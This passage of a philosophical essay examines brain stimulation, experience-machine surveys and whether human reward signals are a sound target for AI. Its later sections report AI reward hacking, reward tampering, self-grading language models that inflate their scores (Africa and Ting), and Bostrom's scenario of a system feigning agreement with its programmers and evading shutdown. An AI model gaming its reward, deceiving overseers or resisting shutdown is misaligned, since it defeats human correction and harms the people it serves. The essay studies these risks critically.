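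Frank answers the pacemaker comparison well. Few patients know how fast their hearts should beat, but everyone knows something about their own mood. The man had also tried both settings, and he made his request at 3 volts, when he felt about normal, so the request didn't come from euphoria. He came close to being the informed judge that desire theorists ask for. Synofzik's point about leaving room for good events counts strongly against 4 volts, where the man already rated himself 10 and a friend's visit couldn't have raised his rating. It counts less against "a little happier", which might have meant 3.5 volts.

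Stimulation can raise mood too far. *Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation* (Coutinho, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) documents a case on film in a patient treated for Parkinson's disease. In *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, 30 per cent of the researchers interviewed mentioned unwanted effects on personality and identity, including mania and hypomania. Some patients don't recognise that their state of mind is harming them. A hypomanic person may feel wonderful while she loses her marriage and savings, so her report that all is well isn't enough to show that it is.

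Schermer discusses the harder case of a young Dutch woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder who suddenly felt very happy at one stimulation setting, although her compulsions hadn't improved. She begged her psychiatrist, Damiaan Denys, to keep that setting. He switched it off, saying that his job was to rid her of her complaints, not to make her happy.

Schermer doesn't find that reason fully convincing, because medicine also aims at quality of life, but she still thinks stopping was probably justified. She relies on Sumner's account of authentic satisfaction. She expects that a woman who knew the current caused her mood, and that she was as disabled as before, would probably not judge her life to be going better. But the woman said she finally felt well, so she seems to have judged that her life was going better. She might have changed her mind after a month, but because of Denys's decision,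 nobody found out. Schermer allows that an informed patient could be better off with artificial happiness if the only alternative were misery.

Philosophers also disagree about when a stimulated patient's judgement is her own. Schermer thinks a patient's new outlook is her own if she understands how it came about and approves of it afterwards, while other philosophers require her to approve beforehand. The stimulated woman could easily meet Schermer's condition but not theirs. Schermer argues that even a patient who meets both has no right to demand the treatment, because respect for autonomy protects people from unwanted interference but doesn't oblige a surgeon to do whatever they ask. That argument may justify Denys's refusal, but it doesn't settle whether the happier setting would have been good for his patient.

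### Restoring a life and replacing it

What the Dutch woman got from her happy setting was quite different from what Mayberg's patients describe. A simple formula makes the difference clearer. Let a person's feeling at a given moment be

feeling = k × e + c

Here e is how well things are going around her, k is how strongly she responds to them, and c is whatever her brain or an implant adds regardless of e. The numbers are invented.

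| | k | c | A friend visits (e = 4) | A dull afternoon (e = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe depression | 0.2 | −5 | −4.2 | −4.8 |
| Successful treatment | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Stimulated life | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Raised mood, normal response | 1 | 2 | 6 | 3 |

Mayberg and Schlaepfer disagree about what depression is, but under the formula both could be describing a restored life. Mayberg thinks depression is fundamentally a kind of mental pain, and compares her treatment to taking a foot off the brake, which amounts to raising c from −5 to 0. Schlaepfer thinks the central symptom is that nothing gives the patient pleasure, so for him treatment mainly has to raise k. Either way, the patient's friends and work affect how she feels again, whereas in the stimulated life they make no difference to it.

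The man in Tübingen came close to the stimulated life for a few minutes. He rated himself 10 out of 10 while a doctor adjusted his stimulator, though nothing else about his circumstances had changed. His later request looks more like a request for the life in the last row, which resembles the richer life that Pearce hopes for. A theorist who values friendship and work could welcome that life, or most successful treatments for depression, without approving of sixty years of stimulation in bed.

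*Losing Meaning*, a philosophical article on brain interventions and identity, says that some patients report alienation, a loss of vitality or "feeling like a robot" after stimulation. Researchers dispute how common this is and whether the stimulation causes it.

A hedonist will object that 7 is still more than 4, and clinical evidence can't resolve that objection. It also can't show how common stimulated lives would be if people could choose them. Doctors aim for relief and turn the current down when a patient becomes euphoric, as Synofzik and Denys both did, so the patients we know about live fairly ordinary lives partly because their doctors chose the setting.

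No study has kept a healthy person at the equivalent of 4 volts for a month, let alone for decades, so we don't know whether the happiness would last or turn into craving or anxiety, or whether the person would still care about anyone. Nobody seems to have measured k directly, though that would be much easier. Patients could use two settings that their doctors already consider safe, without knowing which was on, and note several times a day what they were doing and how they felt. If a friend's visit raised their ratings less at the higher setting, the current would be starting to replace their response to the friend.

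## Whether reluctance to plug in is good evidence

Nobody has lived anything like the stimulated life, so the case against it rests partly on how people react when they imagine it. Most research on that reaction concerns a different device. In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) asks you to imagine that neuropsychologists could stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached. You would choose two years of experiences from a large library, come out briefly to choose the next two, and never know while inside that none of it was happening. Other people could plug in too, so nobody would need you to stay out.

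Nozick expects us to refuse to plug in, and gives three reasons. We want to do certain things, not just feel as if we were doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, but there is no answer to whether someone who has floated in a tank for years is brave or kind. And the machine would limit us to a man-made reality, with no contact with anything deeper.

Improving the experience machine doesn't change Nozick's mind about plugging in. He imagines a transformation machine that first makes you as brave or kind as you like, and a result machine that produces whatever effects you would have had on the world. He thinks the most disturbing thing about such machines is that they would live our lives for us.

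### How the electrode differs from the machine

The experience machine supplies a convincing imitation of a full life, whereas the electrode supplies only reward, or at best pleasure. Nozick's points about doing things and being a certain sort of person apply at least as strongly to the woman with the implant, who lies in bed and has little chance to be brave. Anyone who thinks she would be badly off with only a perfect imitation of friendship should presumably think she would also be badly off without even the imitation.

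That reasoning fails for people who refuse the machine only because they hate being fooled, since nobody is fooling the woman with the implant. When Nozick returned to the subject in 1989, he described a deceived man who is proud of his art and his family, although the critics snicker at him, his wife is unfaithful and his children detest him. Few of us would wish such a life on our children, however happy it felt.

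Rejecting the electrode gives someone even less reason to reject the machine. She might find sixty years of a single sensation unbearably monotonous, and still be happy to enter a machine where she would seem to fall in love and hear Haydn conduct. Some readers of *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, an online essay about a machine that gives "maximal, beyond-orgasmic pleasure", reacted roughly this way. One would have accepted a simulated world with himself in charge, and another doubted that a device offering unvaried pleasure could provide what was promised.

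### From "I would not plug in" to "it would be worse for me"

Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, set out a simple form of the argument from the machine. If hedonism were true, the vast majority of reasonable people would connect. They wouldn't, so hedonism is false. The first premise is doubtful, since reasonable people can be wrong about what is good for them, or care about other things more. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* therefore prefers an argument about what best explains the refusals. Applied to the implant, it would go like this:

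1. Most people would refuse the implant, even if it brought them far more pleasure.
2. They would refuse because they think the stimulated life would be worse for them.
3. They think this because they value something besides pleasure, and not because of a misunderstanding or a bias.
4. The best explanation of why so many people value that other thing is that it really is good for them.

People can refuse for reasons that have nothing to do with their own good, so Premise 2 needs support. Some students in a survey by the philosopher Dan Weijers cited responsibilities to others. Some philosophers surveyed by Guido Löhr gave similar answers, and one wrote that his girlfriend would be sad. These may be excellent reasons for staying out, but they don't imply that life in the machine would be worse for the person in it. Heathwood would likewise turn down the billionaire's offer of a new life, even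 though he believes that life would be better for him.

Premise 3 faces a different problem, because people don't always accept the story as the philosopher tells it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of the students who refused in Weijers's survey doubted something the story guarantees, such as that the machine would work. Another 9 per cent said coming out every two years would be depressing. Weijers also discounted answers that called the machine scary or unnatural, but this seems too strict, since the machine's artificiality is one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing.

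Even if people do value contact with reality for its own sake, it might not be good for them. Many people value wealth, but we don't conclude from this that wealth is part of well-being. Nozick claims that contact with reality matters whether or not we want it, and that we want it because it matters, which no survey could establish. A desire theorist doesn't need to show that it matters independently of our desires, because on her view not wanting the machine makes it worse for the people who don't want it. But she then has to say that the machine would be better for the minority who do want it.

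### People who are told they are already inside

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave Nozick's original story to 79 first-year students of marketing and philosophy. Sixty-six of them, or 84 per cent, preferred reality. So Nozick was right about what most people would say, at least among students.

In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard published a test of whether people who say they would not plug in say so because they value reality. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a man in sunglasses comes to your door one Saturday morning and explains that your whole life so far has been a computer program. *A Response to Experience Machine* (2022) quotes a version in which he adds that this was a mistake, because somebody else should have been connected. You can go back to your real life or stay, and if you stay, your memory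 of the conversation will be deleted.

De Brigard gave different versions of the scenario to groups of 24 students. In one, the student's real self is in a maximum-security prison, and 87 per cent chose to stay in the machine. In another, the real self is a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, and 50 per cent stayed. About as many stayed when the scenario didn't describe life outside. When De Brigard added that life outside was nothing like the life they knew, 59 per cent stayed.

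He attributes this to status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for leaving things as they are. On his account, people refuse Nozick's machine because it would take them away from the life they have, and they hesitate to leave a machine they have always lived in for the same reason. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still defends this explanation and adds risk aversion. He also points to people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

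The prison version is poor evidence for him because anyone might prefer a pleasant illusion to a cell, however much they valued reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy nevertheless relies on its finding that only 13 per cent chose reality. The other versions are more useful, but with 24 students, a result of 50 per cent is compatible with a true figure between about 30 and 70 per cent.

These results also count partly against De Brigard. If people cared only about pleasure and keeping things as they are, hardly anyone would leave the machine for a life they had no reason to think would be better. Yet 41 per cent chose to leave even after being told that life outside would be completely unfamiliar. Curiosity might explain some of this, but an attraction to reality seems at least as likely. Rowland (2017) notes in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that De Brigard's stories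 make status quo bias favour the machine rather than removing it.

### Boris

Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking students about a stranger called Boris, who has just learned that he has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one for the rest of his life, and he won't remember choosing. The students had to ignore the effects on other people and say which would be best for Boris. Of about eighty students, 54.5 per cent chose the machine.

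Weijers tested two other versions between Nozick's story and this one. His later slides, *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018), give the differences between neighbouring versions, from which we can estimate how many people chose the machine in each.

| Version of the story | Chose the machine |
|---|---|
| Nozick's original, choosing for yourself | 16% |
| Clearer story, choosing for yourself | about 32% |
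| Clearer story, choosing for a stranger | about 44% |
| Stranger who has already spent half his life in the machine | 55% |

Only the last change, which shifted answers by about 12 percentage points, deals directly with the status quo. More of the total shift came from telling the story more clearly, so misunderstanding may have distorted the original answers more than attachment to the familiar did.

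The effect of asking about a stranger instead of oneself is harder to interpret. Weijers thinks detachment makes people more rational, and it may well make them less frightened. But it may also make them less attentive, since it is easy to forget that a stranger's friends matter to him. Nozick asked what we would want for our children, and a parent answering that question cares about the child's good but isn't choosing a life for herself.

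Rowland also objects that Boris's life in the machine would be far more enjoyable than his real one. Someone could believe that reality, as well as pleasure, is good for people and still choose the machine for him, because they think this much extra pleasure outweighs the loss of reality. The same view would explain why more of De Brigard's students left the machine for Monaco than for prison.

To test this, Rowland recruited 81 people online and changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. Seventy-three (90 per cent) chose reality for him. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had apparently ticked the wrong box or thought that the machine would be safer or more pleasant after all.

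### Real friends and familiar ones

The philosopher Basil Smith offered another explanation of De Brigard's results, which is that people who leave the machine lose everyone they know. Wanting to keep particular people isn't obviously a bias. A father who refuses to exchange his daughter for an equally charming one isn't irrationally favoring the status quo. In *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) treats it as an open question whether such attachments are biases.

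The 2018 slides report Weijers's attempt to measure how much the attachments matter. He asked 140 American adults whether they should accept a permanent place in a machine that would give them vastly more enjoyable experiences, including time with improved versions of the people they liked. This time 42 per cent said yes. When he told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own and would never be in contact again, 68 per cent said yes.

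So part of the reluctance that seems to come from caring about reality comes from caring about other people. But 32 per cent still said they would not plug in, even though they would be lonely in reality and the machine would offer a happy imitation of the company they had lost.

The electrode wouldn't even offer the imitation. If the woman's attachment to her friends is reasonable, some of our reluctance on her behalf is a response to a real loss, and discounting it as bias would assume that hedonism is true. To separate the effect of her attachments from other sources of reluctance, we could reverse her case as De Brigard reversed Nozick's. Suppose she is fifty and has had the implant for twenty-five years. Her old friends have moved on, and a surgeon offers to remove the wire so that she can retrain and meet new people. A preference for the status quo would now favour keeping the implant.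 Many people would probably still want it removed, though that is a guess until somebody asks them.

Weijers also found that people who had felt more depressed in the past week were more willing to plug in, as were people more interested in virtual reality. He tested many traits without correcting for multiple comparisons, so some of these links may be due to chance. The link with depression makes sense, though, because a miserable person gives up less by plugging in.

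### Pills and pure pleasure

Most of these surveys ask people to choose between pleasure and reality, but the implant does not change how the woman perceives the world. A survey by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, published in 2018, is closer to her situation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 29 per cent of their participants accepted an experience machine, while 53 per cent accepted an "experience pill", which would make them feel much better without changing what they perceived. Some of the hostility to the machine therefore seems to concern tanks and illusions, and the implant involves neither.

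The pill is still easier to accept than the stimulated life, because a person who takes it can go to work and see her friends. It resembles the raised mood the patient in Tübingen asked for, or the hours Smart's operator spends at his switch after work. Someone could welcome any of these and still be appalled by the prospect of sixty years in bed receiving stimulation.

Inglis (2021), in *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, comes closest to asking about the electrode. She argues that experience machines can't test hedonism because they offer a rich life, with chances to pursue truth and beauty as well as pleasure. In her scenario, every sentient being is connected to a machine that gives only a constant high, like that of heroin. She asked participants at a Chinese university whether this was a good future that we should desire to achieve, and 5.3 per cent said yes, according to the Internet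 Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

That is an overwhelming rejection, and the participants came from outside the English-speaking universities where De Brigard and Weijers found theirs. But a good future isn't the same as a good life for one person. A participant might object that nobody would be left to make discoveries or look after the planet, or that it would be wrong to connect everybody. The comparison with heroin is also a problem, because everyone knows that heroin harms people. Participants may also have imagined being bored, which the story rules out.

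Even a better question would help only if people could imagine what it describes. *Cognitive Enhancement as Transformative Experience* describes a study in which people watched short videos about hypothetical brain devices that might improve memory or the ability to find words. The participants could discuss the ethics in general, but some found it hard to imagine having the improved abilities themselves. Decades of intense pleasure must be harder to picture than a better memory.

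### The argument that bias explains the refusals

A debunking argument shows that people would have made a judgement whether or not it was true, so the fact that they made it is little evidence for it. The judgement could still be true. De Brigard's version relies on status quo bias, but others rely on different influences.

Matthew Silverstein has argued that our preference for reality comes from pleasure. We have learned to want friends and achievements because they usually make us happy, and we go on wanting them in imaginary cases where they wouldn't. The full argument assumes that pleasure shapes all our desires, which is doubtful, but a modest version applies well to the implant. In ordinary life, people who lie in bed and give up everything for one intense sensation usually end up wretched, and most of us have seen or read about this happening. We might therefore recoil from the woman's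 life out of habit, even after learning that her pleasure will last.

Philosophers' judgments about Nozick's experience machine may be little more reliable than other people's. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosophers in Löhr's study gave inconsistent answers to different versions of the story and were only slightly more consistent than other people. Among those who chose reality, 46 per cent of the philosophers and 39 per cent of the others relied on a reason that ignored or added to the terms of the story. Philosophers may also have a bias of their own, because for decades their textbooks presented the machine as a refutation of hedonism.

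Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, describes how hedonists use the varying results to deny that there is any widespread intuition against their view. They have a point about Nozick's original story. But people's judgements may change with the wording because the wording changes what is at stake. Losing one's friends, being deceived and being locked up are different things, so we should expect people's answers to vary with them.

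### Comparing lives without choosing one

Another reply to the debunkers is to compare lives without asking anyone to choose between them. Crisp, whose 2006 article otherwise defends hedonism, describes two lives that feel exactly the same. One contains a great novel, scientific discoveries, courage and love, and the other is a perfect copy in an experience machine. Nobody has to move from one to the other, so there is no status quo to protect. Hedonism implies that the lives are equally good for the people who live them, but most of us think the first is better.

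Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that moral considerations affect our judgment here, because the person who writes the novel and makes the discoveries also benefits other people. We could test this by supposing that the novel is never published and the discoveries lead to nothing, though this would also remove some of the achievement.

Buscicchi (2021), in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, raises a more serious difficulty, the "freebie problem". When pleasure is equal, a person who chooses reality gives up no pleasure. Suppose a hedonist is 95 per cent sure that contact with reality is worthless, but allows a 5 per cent chance that it adds 10 points to a life. Choosing reality gives her an expected gain of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points, so even she should choose it. The 90 per cent in Rowland's survey might therefore show only that people aren't certain of hedonism.

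This objection works well against a forced choice, which Rowland's participants faced. It works less well against their explanations, since most of them said that reality matters in itself, and only one of the 73 said the choice made no difference. It also doesn't undermine Crisp's comparison when the question is which life is *better*, because a convinced hedonist could answer that they are equal.

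For the implant, the matching comparison is the earlier one between two women held at 7, only one of whom has a friend who visits. People can prefer the life with the friend without giving up any pleasure, so their preference doesn't show how much friendship is worth. A test of that would have to make them give up some pleasure for friendship, as in the original comparison of 420 with 120, and then fear and habit can influence their answers again.

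### How much the reluctance counts for

Reluctance to plug in is weak evidence that the stimulated life would be worse if people would be almost as reluctant when it wasn't. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the life would be worse for her and that it wouldn't, and then finds that she recoils from it. If people would recoil nine times in ten when such a life was worse and eight times in ten when it wasn't, her reaction raises the probability that it would be worse only to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.53. If careful wording of the scenario reduced the second figure to three in ten, the same reaction would raise the probability to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75.

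The immediate revulsion at the electrode is probably closer to the first case. It is mixed with thoughts of heroin, bedsores and abandoned friends, and the people who feel it have never experienced the stimulation. The considered judgement that she would be better off with her friends, at the same level of pleasure, deserves more trust, because it doesn't depend on fear of the device or on any loss of pleasure.

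The surveys also suggest that reality matters less to people than Nozick supposed. In Weijers's clearer versions, where the machine offered much more pleasure and a convincing life, between about a third and two-thirds of participants chose it, whereas about one in twenty of Inglis's participants approved of pure pleasure for everyone. The questions were too different for an exact comparison, but many people who could do without real friends apparently still want the experience of having some. These results therefore give little support to a hedonist who hopes to defend direct brain stimulation by debunking people's reluctance to enter Nozick's machine. Her opponents also can't tell from them whether enough pleasure would make up for the loss, because the people who rejected pure pleasure never had to say how much would have changed their minds.

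## Why human reward functions are a risky target for AI

An AI system that promoted people's reward would have to decide, perhaps for millions of people at once, whether enough pleasure could make up for losing their friends. Most people will never have to make that decision.

Butlin asks how to give powerful, independent AI agents values that make their actions benefit us. He starts from computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal that such agents should learn what individual people value and take their objectives from that. An agent serving the public might learn what many people value and promote some combination of those values.

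A smoker may choose a cigarette, wish he hadn't, and believe that smoking is worthless, while his brain has learned to assign a high value to the next one. An AI agent that promoted "what he values" would act differently depending on whether it had learned his choices, his wishes, his beliefs, or the values stored in his brain. Butlin distinguishes people's choices, their attitudes (such as desires and beliefs about what is good), the values their brains store for actions and outcomes, and their dispositions to treat things as valuable. Reward functions belong to the last group.

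AI researchers also use "reward function" for the rule that scores an AI system. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) explains that this rule could represent a user's instructions, informed preferences or well-being. Butlin asks what would happen if the AI's objective came from the person's own innate reward function.

### Butlin's test

Butlin proposes that a set of someone's values is a good target for AI only if a life that scored highly on a measure derived from them would be good for that person. He applies this test without first settling what well-being is, using Fletcher's list of goods as a rough check on what a high-scoring life might lack. He also advises being wary of any target that would give a high score to a life of simulated experience or direct brain stimulation, since many philosophers think such a life wouldn't be good.

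Reward functions have an initial appeal as a target for AI. Butlin calls them our most fundamental values because we learn our other values from them. If a woman who loves sailing moved far from the sea, an AI system that understood the rewards behind her hobby could help her find something else to enjoy.

A life high in reward would normally contain plenty of food, good relationships and little physical suffering. Butlin thinks happiness would presumably follow if the life was good in other ways. The goods most likely to be missing are knowledge, achievement and others that involve developed capacities.

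He has a partial answer to that worry too. People seem to be innately curious, and some researchers propose that this is partly because progress in learning is itself rewarding. Suppose a learner's reward is the monthly drop in the number of sentences she misunderstands out of a hundred. If she goes from 40 to 30, she gets a reward of 10. She gets no reward from a book she already understands perfectly or from a page of random letters, because she can't improve at either. To keep her reward high, she has to keep moving on to harder books.

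That would bring knowledge and skill into the high-reward life, though not necessarily knowledge worth having. A person might make as much progress learning an endless supply of trivia as learning Portuguese. Still, if people could get reward only in the usual ways, an AI system that gave them a lot of it would probably do them a lot of good.

If Barto is right to treat reward as an internal signal, a surgeon can use brain stimulation to produce a high-reward life without the food, friends or learning that normally produce it. Butlin's doubts about how reward relates to pleasure, and about whether people have a single reward function, make the problem worse, because a designer who isn't sure what reward measures can't be sure that raising it helps anyone.

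### Why a capable system would find the exception

Butlin's test has two readings. If it requires only that high-reward lives are usually good, human reward functions may well pass, since hardly anyone today gets high reward from an electrode. If it requires that every high-reward life is good, a life of brain stimulation may be enough to make them fail.

The looser reading would be enough for a parent who uses a child's smiles as a rough guide, but not for a powerful AI system, because the system helps determine which high-scoring life the person gets.

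Suppose one plan in every thousand raises a woman's reward by stimulating her brain, and the other 999 improve her circumstances. A stimulation plan always scores higher than the others. A system draws some number of plans at random and carries out the one with the highest score.

| Plans the system considers | Chance that it chooses stimulation |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
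| 10,000 | more than 99.9% |

The woman's reward function is the same in every row. Reward is an excellent guide to what is good for her when a system considers ten plans, but if stimulation is bad for her, it is a terrible guide when the system considers ten thousand. A real system wouldn't draw plans at random, but that does little to reduce the risk, since any system trained on the scientific literature would already have learned about brain stimulation from Olds and Milner's rat experiments.

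Experiments have shown the same pattern in simpler settings. *Law Informs Code* (2022) quotes a study by Pan and colleagues in which more capable agents often earned higher scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring rule, while doing worse on the measure the designers cared about.

Stimulation could also be the cheapest plan. Giving the woman a close friend requires another person who likes her back, and building a career takes years. One operation could replace both. A system serving thousands of people on a limited budget would have even more reason to choose stimulation, because the money it saved on each person could pay for another implant.

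This matters more because David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, have proposed building systems that learn from similar signals. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) proposes that AI agents learn from "grounded" rewards, meaning signals that come from the world. Some would come from people, who might report whether a cake was tasty, how tired they felt after exercise, or how much a headache hurt. A user could also say how satisfied she was, and the system would adjust its reward function accordingly.

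*“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Steven Byrnes, 2025) argues that a system can raise such a score without helping anyone. If a user asks to improve their fitness and the system measures this by steps on a wearable tracker, it could strap the tracker to a paint shaker. If the reward includes people's signals of happiness and distress, the system could force or modify people to show more happiness and less distress. Silver has suggested that human distress would correct a system that was going wrong, but a brain implant could defeat that safeguard by preventing the person from feeling distress.

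A system would also have to work out what people find rewarding, probably in part by watching what they do. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes a common model for this, on which people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes:

P(c) ∝ exp(β × E[U(c)])

P(c) is the probability of choosing option c, E[U(c)] is how much the person can expect to get from it, and β is how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose a patient can press a button for the current or phone a friend, and she presses the button 99 times out of 100. With β set to 1, the system infers that the current is worth ln 99 (about 4.6) points more to her than the call. It would infer the same about Heath's patient with epilepsy if he had pressed that often at the site that irritated him. A system that relied on this model would treat compulsion as evidence of great reward, and might then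 supply more of whatever caused the compulsion.

### Bostrom's electrodes

The idea that a well-meaning AI system might wirehead people predates Butlin's argument and became well known through the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to John Danaher's summary for IEET, Bostrom first imagines giving a superintelligent system the goal of making people smile, which it achieves by paralysing their faces into permanent grins. If the programmers rule out direct interference with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If they ask it to make people happy instead, it might implant electrodes in their pleasure centres and leave them in a permanent "bliss loop".

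In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) uses the term "perverse instantiation" for achieving a goal in a way that fits its wording but horrifies the people who set it. He saw the difficulty as partly technical. Programming languages have no built-in term for happiness, so a programmer would have to define it using mathematical operations and the contents of computer memory.

The worry that an AI would misunderstand its instructions is now dated, since today's language models can explain why somebody who asks to be happier probably doesn't want brain surgery. But Bostrom also considered a system that understands what its programmers meant. If its final goal is to make people happy, he argues, it will follow the programmers' intentions only so far as that helps it achieve the goal. It might even pretend to share their aims until they could no longer stop it.

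Butlin's problem remains even if the designers word the goal well. If they chose to promote human reward and the system learned each person's reward function perfectly, brain stimulation might still be the best way to do what they asked.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that people often mistakenly write reward functions for AI that mix what they want for its own sake with what they want only as a means to it. Human reward signals may be such means. If they are useful mainly because they steer us towards food, company and safety, a system that maximised them would be treating a means as an end. Hedonists would reply that at least one of these signals, pleasure, is an end in itself.

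### What uncertainty does to the choice

A hypothetical example shows how promoting reward differs from promoting what is good for someone. An AI system can either improve a woman's circumstances or stimulate her brain for the rest of her life. The two options are scored on a new scale, where 100 is the highest possible score for a whole life.

| Plan | Reward | Well-being if the hedonist verdict is right | Well-being if it is wrong |
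|---|---|---|---|
| Improve her circumstances | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Stimulate her brain | 100 | 100 | 5 |

The "hedonist verdict" is that the stimulated life is as good as its reward is high. Let p be the probability that this is right. A system that promotes reward compares 100 with 60 and chooses stimulation. A system that promotes expected well-being has to compare 60 with

100p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 95p

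Stimulation is better only if 95p is more than 55, so p must be above about 0.58. If p is 0.2, the expected well-being from stimulation is 24, and improving her circumstances is much better. The system that promotes reward would still stimulate her, even if p were 0.01, because its calculation doesn't include p.

The 58 per cent threshold depends heavily on the figure of 5 for the well-being from stimulation if the hedonist verdict is wrong. Someone who thinks that pleasure is one real good among several might put that figure at 40, which would lower the threshold to 33 per cent. If the stimulation produced a joyless craving worth −20, the threshold would rise to 67 per cent. The calculation also puts rival theories of well-being on a single scale, and it isn't clear how to do that. But the reward-promoting system would act the same way whatever figures were chosen for well-being.

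A mistake that nobody can undo makes the case for waiting stronger. Suppose the woman has sixty years to live, and that after thirty of them researchers discover for certain whether the hedonist verdict is right. If the system improves her circumstances for the first thirty years, she gets 30 points. It can then choose the better plan for the rest of her life, worth 50 points if the verdict is right and 30 if it is wrong. Her expected total is

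30 + 50p + 30(1 − p) = 60 + 20p

If the system stimulates her from the start and nobody can reverse it, her expected total is still 5 + 95p, which is higher only if p is above about 0.73. If someone could stop the stimulation after thirty years and give her back an ordinary life, the threshold would return to 0.58, so irreversibility accounts for the whole difference.

A surgeon can switch off the woman's implant, but she might beg to keep it, and she would have lost her friends and thirty years of practice at everything else. The AI system might also be hard to stop. Byrnes argues that a system good enough at planning would plan around its programmers' attempts to shut it down. If it had stimulated everyone, nobody would be left living an ordinary life for comparison, and perhaps nobody would still be doing the research meant to settle the question.

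### The hedonist's reply

A hedonist can object that this argument is circular, because calling stimulation a failure of the target assumes that the stimulated life is bad, which hedonists deny. If pleasure is all that makes a life good, and the pleasure of stimulation matches the strength of the reward signal, then a system that put an electrode in every head and reliably looked after everyone would have done what we should want.

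Butlin's advice to be wary of targets that favour stimulated lives draws on our reluctance to plug in, and some of that reluctance comes from fear, habit and misreading the story. The reply is fair against anyone who treats the reluctance as proof that the hedonist verdict is false, but wariness doesn't require proof. On the original figures, someone who gives the verdict a 40 per cent chance of being true should still object to a system that would act as though it were certain.

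Many hedonists should object too, because their verdict depends on two claims. Suppose a hedonist is 90 per cent sure that only pleasure matters. After reading about lever-pressing rats and patients who wanted more current than they enjoyed, she is 60 per cent sure that the stimulation would feel good for decades. If we treat these claims as independent and count the stimulated life as worth 5 if either is false, her p is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, which is below the threshold even for a reversible operation. She would want the system to find out whether the current felt good before switching it on for sixty years, but the reward score gives it no reason to check.

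The argument won't persuade a hedonist who is sure of both claims, and given her beliefs, it shouldn't. Uncertainty can also count in favour of stimulation. If the hedonist verdict is right, every person who gets better circumstances instead of an implant loses 40 points, and a permanent ban on stimulation would be a terrible mistake. So the argument gives us a reason not to let a system decide by reward alone, but no reason to rule out stimulation forever.

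### Wireheading a person and wireheading itself

AI researchers use "wireheading" more often for an AI system that interferes with its own reward than for direct brain stimulation. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks. With two diamonds and one rock there, it gets 1. If it could rewrite the rule so that rocks counted in its favour, it would get 3 without moving anything.

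When an AI tampers with its own reward, nobody touches a human brain. If an assistant looking after the woman did this, she might stop getting any help. Bostrom imagines a worse case, in which a superintelligent system fixes its reward signal at the maximum and then takes control of every resource it can in pursuit of more reward. That could kill people, but it wouldn't give them lives of brain stimulation.

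The two problems overlap when a system's reward depends on a person's. Everitt and colleagues count it as tampering when a system inappropriately influences the information that its reward function receives. If the designers had used the woman's reward signal to measure how well her life was going, stimulating her brain would be tampering, like holding a match under a thermostat. But if their goal was a high reward signal itself, the measurement would be accurate and stimulation would achieve the goal. The system could therefore wirehead her without tampering with its own reward.

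Africa and Ting tested whether language models would learn to inflate their own reward. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. They used three arrangements:

- the model did the task, and an outside measure of its work set the reward
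- the model also graded its own work, but the outside measure still set the reward
- the model graded its own work, and that grade was the reward

A short proof shows that in the third arrangement, a reward-maximizing model should always give itself full marks. Suppose honest work earns at most 0.2 per round, a perfect self-grade earns 1, and γ, the discount factor for later rewards, is 0.9. A model that always gives itself full marks collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. If it works honestly in the first round and then returns to full marks, it collects at most 0.2 + 9 = 9.2. Working honestly in that round lowers its total by at least 0.8, whatever the value of γ.

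After training on summaries, the Llama model that set its own reward gave itself about 0.95 out of 1, while its accuracy, measured externally, was about 0.05. When the reward came from outside grading instead, its accuracy was about 0.20. The self-grading model had learned to give itself high grades largely without summarizing accurately. Mistral also inflated its grades on arithmetic but kept an accuracy of 0.75, so a model can inflate its reward and still do some of the task.

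On summaries, self-grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they determined the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't, so the incentive accounts for roughly 0.37 of the inflation. The rest looks like ordinary overconfidence. On film reviews, where the right answer is clear, the gap was only about 0.20 even with the incentive.

The models were small, and to inflate a grade they only had to write a higher number. Implanting an electrode is far harder, so the experiment doesn't suggest that today's systems are about to try it. It does support one part of Butlin's worry, that training a system on a score can teach it to raise the score and neglect the work the score was supposed to measure.

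### Systems that people like

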